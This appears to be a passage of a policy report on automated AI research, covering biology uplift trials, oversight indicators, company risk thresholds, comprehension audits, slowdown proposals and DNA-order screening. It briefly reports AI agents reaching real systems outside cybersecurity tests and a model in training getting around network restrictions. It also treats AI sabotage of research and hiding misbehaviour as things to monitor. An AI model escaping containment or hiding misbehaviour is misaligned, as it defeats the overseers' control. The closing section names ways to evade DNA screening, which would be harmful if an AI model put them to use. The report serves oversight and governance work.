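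Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism. The AI only has to match the best human researchers, which makes its work easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, because automating biology or business strategy requires evaluating work that has no clear score. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replies that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can judge it by objective measures such as revenue and try again when it fails.

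The August study supports Carlsmith's plan where people already know how to measure the failures. It offers little evidence on Bowkis and colleagues' main concern, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone still has to judge whether a good benchmark score means safe behaviour in the world. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of this concern, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI's help. If reviewers missed many of the important errors, developers would have good reason to keep people in charge of the overall safety judgement.

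### When to trust a result

A safety result produced by AI deserves more trust when it doesn't depend on the AI's own account of it. A research leader can choose the measure of success before the work begins, keep a test hidden from the agents, and repeat the experiment on a different model. When several results agree, the leader should also ask whether a single mistaken assumption could make them all wrong. If so, the next experiment should test that assumption.

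The standard for trusting automated research should rise with the harm a mistake could do. An agent can safely try hundreds of training methods on a small model, because a bad one wastes only half an hour. People deciding whether to release a much more capable system need to understand the evidence well enough to defend it themselves, even if the review queue delays the decision.

Agents can also do harm during the research. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's investigation of three incidents in 2026 in which agents in cybersecurity tests reached real systems outside the test. Anyone who leaves agents unattended should check beforehand that they are isolated, give them only the access they need, and have someone ready to stop them.

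### Biology and the skill barrier

AI could also help people who intend harm. In biology, the concern is that AI lowers the skill needed to make something dangerous. The effect seems to differ greatly between the stages of research done at a computer and those that need hands-on laboratory skill.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests, using the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. AI working alone often did better than the novices with AI.

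Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Chance could easily explain this difference.

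Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

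The studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had greatly lowered the skill needed for reading and planning, but carrying out the experiments remained a barrier. An official should therefore not treat a high score on a biology benchmark as proof that novices can do the laboratory work. Nor should the trial reassure officials about current AI, because both studies used models from 2025. Newer models may give better practical advice, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also leaves open how much AI helps trained biologists and whether robotic laboratories could do the work that novices failed to do.

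A repeat of the trial with current models would need about 350 people in each group, compared with 76 and 77 in the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%. A trial that measured how far each person gets would need fewer people, since many more complete the early steps than the whole sequence.

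## Governance: what to watch, where to set limits and what to fund

Officials, company leaders and research funders should decide first what to watch, then where to set limits, and then what to fund. Limits can't be enforced on activity that nobody measures, and funders who don't know where research gets stuck may speed up the wrong stage.

### What to watch

In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research with people from AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists the indicators that participants proposed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues) proposes 14 metrics, many of which concern how well people still oversee the work. The table includes some measures from each paper and one that Cunningham and colleagues want, the share of technical advances that AI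 produces.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tasks people hand to AI, and how often they step in | Whether AI is starting to lead the work | People may step in less because they have stopped checking |
| Time between a model's first internal use and its release | How far a company's own tools are ahead of what outsiders can test | A company may also delay a release for safety reasons |
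| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | How much research the company entrusts to AI | It reveals business strategy, so companies resist publishing it |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress | Credit is hard to divide between people and AI |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as which large models to train | Whether AI chooses as well as codes | It relies on what staff report |
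| Defects that got past review | Whether checking keeps up with output | Some defects take months to appear |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | How much oversight the work needs | It counts only the attempts somebody noticed |

How often engineers step in and how many defects get past review are more informative together. When engineers step in less often, AI has probably become more reliable if fewer defects get through, but the engineers have probably stopped checking its work if more do.

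Chan and colleagues suggest comparing defects at different levels of oversight. Suppose 2% of closely reviewed changes are faulty, compared with 6% of lightly reviewed ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, close review would prevent two-thirds of the faults that get through light review. A company can weigh that against the time it would save by reviewing less.

Cunningham and colleagues most want data on how fast companies' methods are becoming more efficient, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to advances.

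Some companies already publish part of this. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish such indicators.

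Judgement is the hardest part to measure. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to generating ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that evidence about them may appear only shortly before full automation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Asking staff how AI influenced a major decision is subjective, but it gives at least some evidence about the top rungs.

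Companies would have to supply most of the data. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments the sensitive details and the public a more general report. Chan and colleagues propose that governments could combine confidential figures into industry-wide totals, while independent researchers estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources.

A legal duty to report could lead company lawyers to restrict what engineers tell officials informally. Whistleblower protection would help, especially if it covers dangerous conduct that is still legal. The duty could also lock in indicators that soon go out of date. Keeping the mandatory list short and letting a regulator revise it would reduce that problem.

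### Models that companies use before release

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model can miss the model's effect on AI research, because companies use their new models internally first. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and the model doubles the pace of its research, the company will have made what used to be a year's progress before the rule applies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) adds that recent high-profile incidents involved models the companies had not released.

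California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, avoid this gap. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, both require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Neither law prescribes particular safeguards or provides a way to check that companies follow their own plans.

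Toner and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. They also find that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does much to reveal how far companies have automated their research. A company in California might therefore have to describe the risks of using AI internally but not report how much of its research AI does.

Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and there was no trusted institution to verify compliance and settle the dispute. Hyperdimensional proposes private auditors under federal oversight, modelled on financial auditing, which costs public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Insurers could require such audits even if no law did.

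Auditing could fail if it becomes a formality, if auditors grow too close to the companies that pay them, or if the cost keeps new companies out. Early drafts of both state laws required audits but didn't specify who would be qualified to do them, and legislators removed the provisions, leaving a gap in the laws. The proposal's author advises organisations that promote independent verification and owns a small stake in an AI insurance company.

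### Testing the companies' thresholds

AI companies have also set limits for themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has two similar levels.

One test case for these thresholds is a company whose AI does 90% of the coding while people still choose almost all the experiments. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives a reason to expect such companies. Models write code well but rarely come up with great research ideas, and deciding which team gets computing power involves office politics that are hard to automate.

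| Threshold | Trigger | Does this company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI capabilities improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI automates research | No |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI does all AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No |
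| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost | No |

What to watch, limit and fund follows from how little of the development time is spent on coding. In the earlier example of a model that takes nine months to develop, coding takes one month, choosing and interpreting experiments takes two, running them takes three, and final training and testing takes three. If AI does 90% of the coding in no time, the project takes 8.1 months, a speed-up of 1.11 times.

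If AI also learned to choose and interpret experiments instantly, and chose so well that the company needed only half as many, the project would take 4.6 months, a speed-up of 1.96. AI would still do 90% of the coding, so a rule based on its share of the code would not reflect the near-doubling in pace. The rule would also burden harmless research, since the liver team would exceed the limit if AI wrote 90% of its image software.

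Anthropic's trigger is better because it is based on progress itself. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the trigger refers to the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, so a survey in which staff feel four times as productive does not meet it. But progress is hard to measure precisely. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot show whether the pace has more than doubled.

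The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If AI already made progress 10% faster during that period, the speed-up relative to research without AI is about 2.1 times instead of 1.9. Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

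A trigger like this can come too late. If a company needs six months of data to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, it will by then have made what used to be a year's progress. If the pace has risen tenfold, it will have made five years' worth. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, since its threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet observed. A stricter rule would apply as soon as a company could no longer rule out the acceleration.

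Anthropic did something similar in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

What a company must do when a model reaches a risk threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security at the High level and, at Critical, a halt to development until suitable safeguards are in place. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to the Critical level. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework. When Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic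 says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this leaves the decision to the people who would lose the most from a delay.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on the people instead of the AI. They cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define a good red line for it, and one said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger.

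In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of a company's work, such as a change to how it trains its models. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can.

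If staff fail the audit, they stop any development or release that depends on the work until they understand it. After repeated failures, their unit can lose its permission to release anything. The company that automates 90% of its coding could fail such an audit long before it reached Anthropic's threshold, because its staff might have approved code that none of them understood.

Auditors can limit the burden by checking a random sample of projects. If 10% of a company's projects have nobody who understands them, checking 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one such project. But a team can understand its work and still be wrong about whether it is safe. No published safety regime for advanced AI includes such audits yet, so an AI company would have to try them before anyone could say how many errors they prevent or how much they delay research.

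### Proposals to slow the pace

The case for slowing down is that safeguards take time to build and test. OpenAI has slowed down several times in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored AI.

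OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions in September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

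These pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks and stay in business. They are weaker evidence about slowing automated research, because OpenAI was responding to security failures and dangerous hacking ability, not to the speed of its progress. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

Other proposals would slow the whole industry. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Bodkin and colleagues report that the essay also includes capability checkpoints. They also cite a proposal by Lifland and others to limit the computing power used for capabilities research and make companies wait before using a new model in AI research.

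Requiring companies to wait before using a new AI model for research would have more effect as the feedback loop gets faster. Suppose each model helps to develop the next, and the required wait is three months. If development takes six months, the wait lengthens each cycle to nine months, and the pace falls by a third. If development takes one month, the wait lengthens each cycle to four months, and the pace falls by three-quarters. Companies could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule need not delay its benefits to customers. An inspector would need access to internal records, though, because a company could break the rule without outsiders noticing.

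A limit on total computing power is easier to check than a limit on computing power used for capabilities research alone. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a company could label an experiment as safety research even if the result also made its models more powerful.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure on which companies could base a slowdown, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

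perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If it is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, so lower is better. Companies could agree not to go below a certain value before a given date.

Perplexity makes an agreement easier to write because it is one number that anyone can calculate from the model's predictions. The companies would have to measure it on the same hidden text and count parts of words in the same way. But perplexity mainly tracks the first stage of training. A company could keep to the limit and still improve its model's coding and research skills in later stages, so this rule too could miss gains in judgement.

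The main objection to all of these proposals is competition, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes game theory research from MIT and Columbia University that suggests rivals can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency. To see why transparency matters, suppose a company can gain a three-month lead by secretly breaking an agreement. If the others find out, the agreement collapses, which the company considers as bad as falling 12 months behind. The company gains on average from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Outside evaluators could raise that chance, but only for companies that let them in, and foreign companies might not join the agreement.

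On 29 September, six US technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it does little to reassure a company that suspects its rivals of cheating.

Since October, both the pressure to slow AI development and the preparations for doing so have grown. Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators and that Amodei has published a five-part plan for legislation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now think an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They published quickly and warn that their model may contain errors. If they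 are right, a law that takes two years to pass and enforce would take effect after the change it was meant to control.

### What to fund

Most automated research outside AI companies is harmless, and governments can influence it more usefully by funding it than by limiting it. Public programmes should fund whichever stage is slowing the rest. If AI proposes 300 promising drugs a month and a laboratory can test only 20, doubling the laboratory's capacity would allow 40 tests a month, while doubling the computing power would not allow any more.

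| What work is waiting for | What to fund | How to tell whether it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Shared robotic laboratories, with staff to run them | Time from request to result |
| Data to guide choices | New measurements, including negative results | Whether predictions improve on cases the AI has not seen |
| Confirmation | Independent repeats of a random sample of results | Share of the sample that other teams reproduce |
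| Expert attention | Paid reviewers and better checking tools | Months from submission to verdict |

The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, aims to connect federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform. It helps most where researchers lack data or computing power. The mission also covers robotic laboratories, which could relieve the shortage of experiments in fields such as materials science. It does much less for a medical project that is waiting for patients to recover, or for a field that already has more results than its reviewers can read.

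Britain's OpenBind project funds physical measurements that AI can learn from. It uses intense X-rays at the Diamond Light Source to record how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Drug design is short of such data, because published structures provide only a small part of what is needed to train a model. But a molecule that attaches to a protein may still do nothing for a patient, so OpenBind eases the bottleneck early in drug discovery but not the one in clinical trials.

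A shared laboratory could let the liver team test several drugs at once, and a database of failed experiments could save it from testing a drug that another group had already ruled out, but neither programme would shorten the team's twelve-week mouse experiment. To choose between them, a funder could ask applicants to keep a three-month record of what delays each piece of work and for how long. Funders could also reserve part of every large grant for repeating and reviewing the results, so that they don't pay for more output than anyone can check.

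### Checkpoints in the laboratory

A dangerous biological design can't infect anyone until someone makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous project even if nobody noticed that AI helped design it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy for screening orders of DNA and related molecules.

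A screening company compares the sequence a customer orders with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This can delay ordinary scientists' work. Suppose 1 in 100,000 orders is dangerous, and the software catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless orders. Out of a million orders, it catches nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking the false alarms takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. That is a small burden for an industry, but a student who waits weeks for an answer may lose a season's experiments. Companies can shorten the wait by approving known laboratories in advance for the sequences they normally work with.

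Screening also has gaps. A customer could split an order between several companies so that no piece looks dangerous, or buy a machine to make DNA in their own laboratory. AI could design a protein that does the same harm as a known toxin but has a different sequence. Regulators can narrow these gaps by having suppliers share records of suspicious orders, requiring the machines to screen what they make, and testing screening software with disguised sequences.

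Robotic laboratories that accept outside requests need similar checks. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial rarely completed the core tasks, with or without AI, but a robotic laboratory could do the hands-on work for them. The operator should therefore know who the customer is and what the whole experiment would produce, since each step may look harmless on its own.
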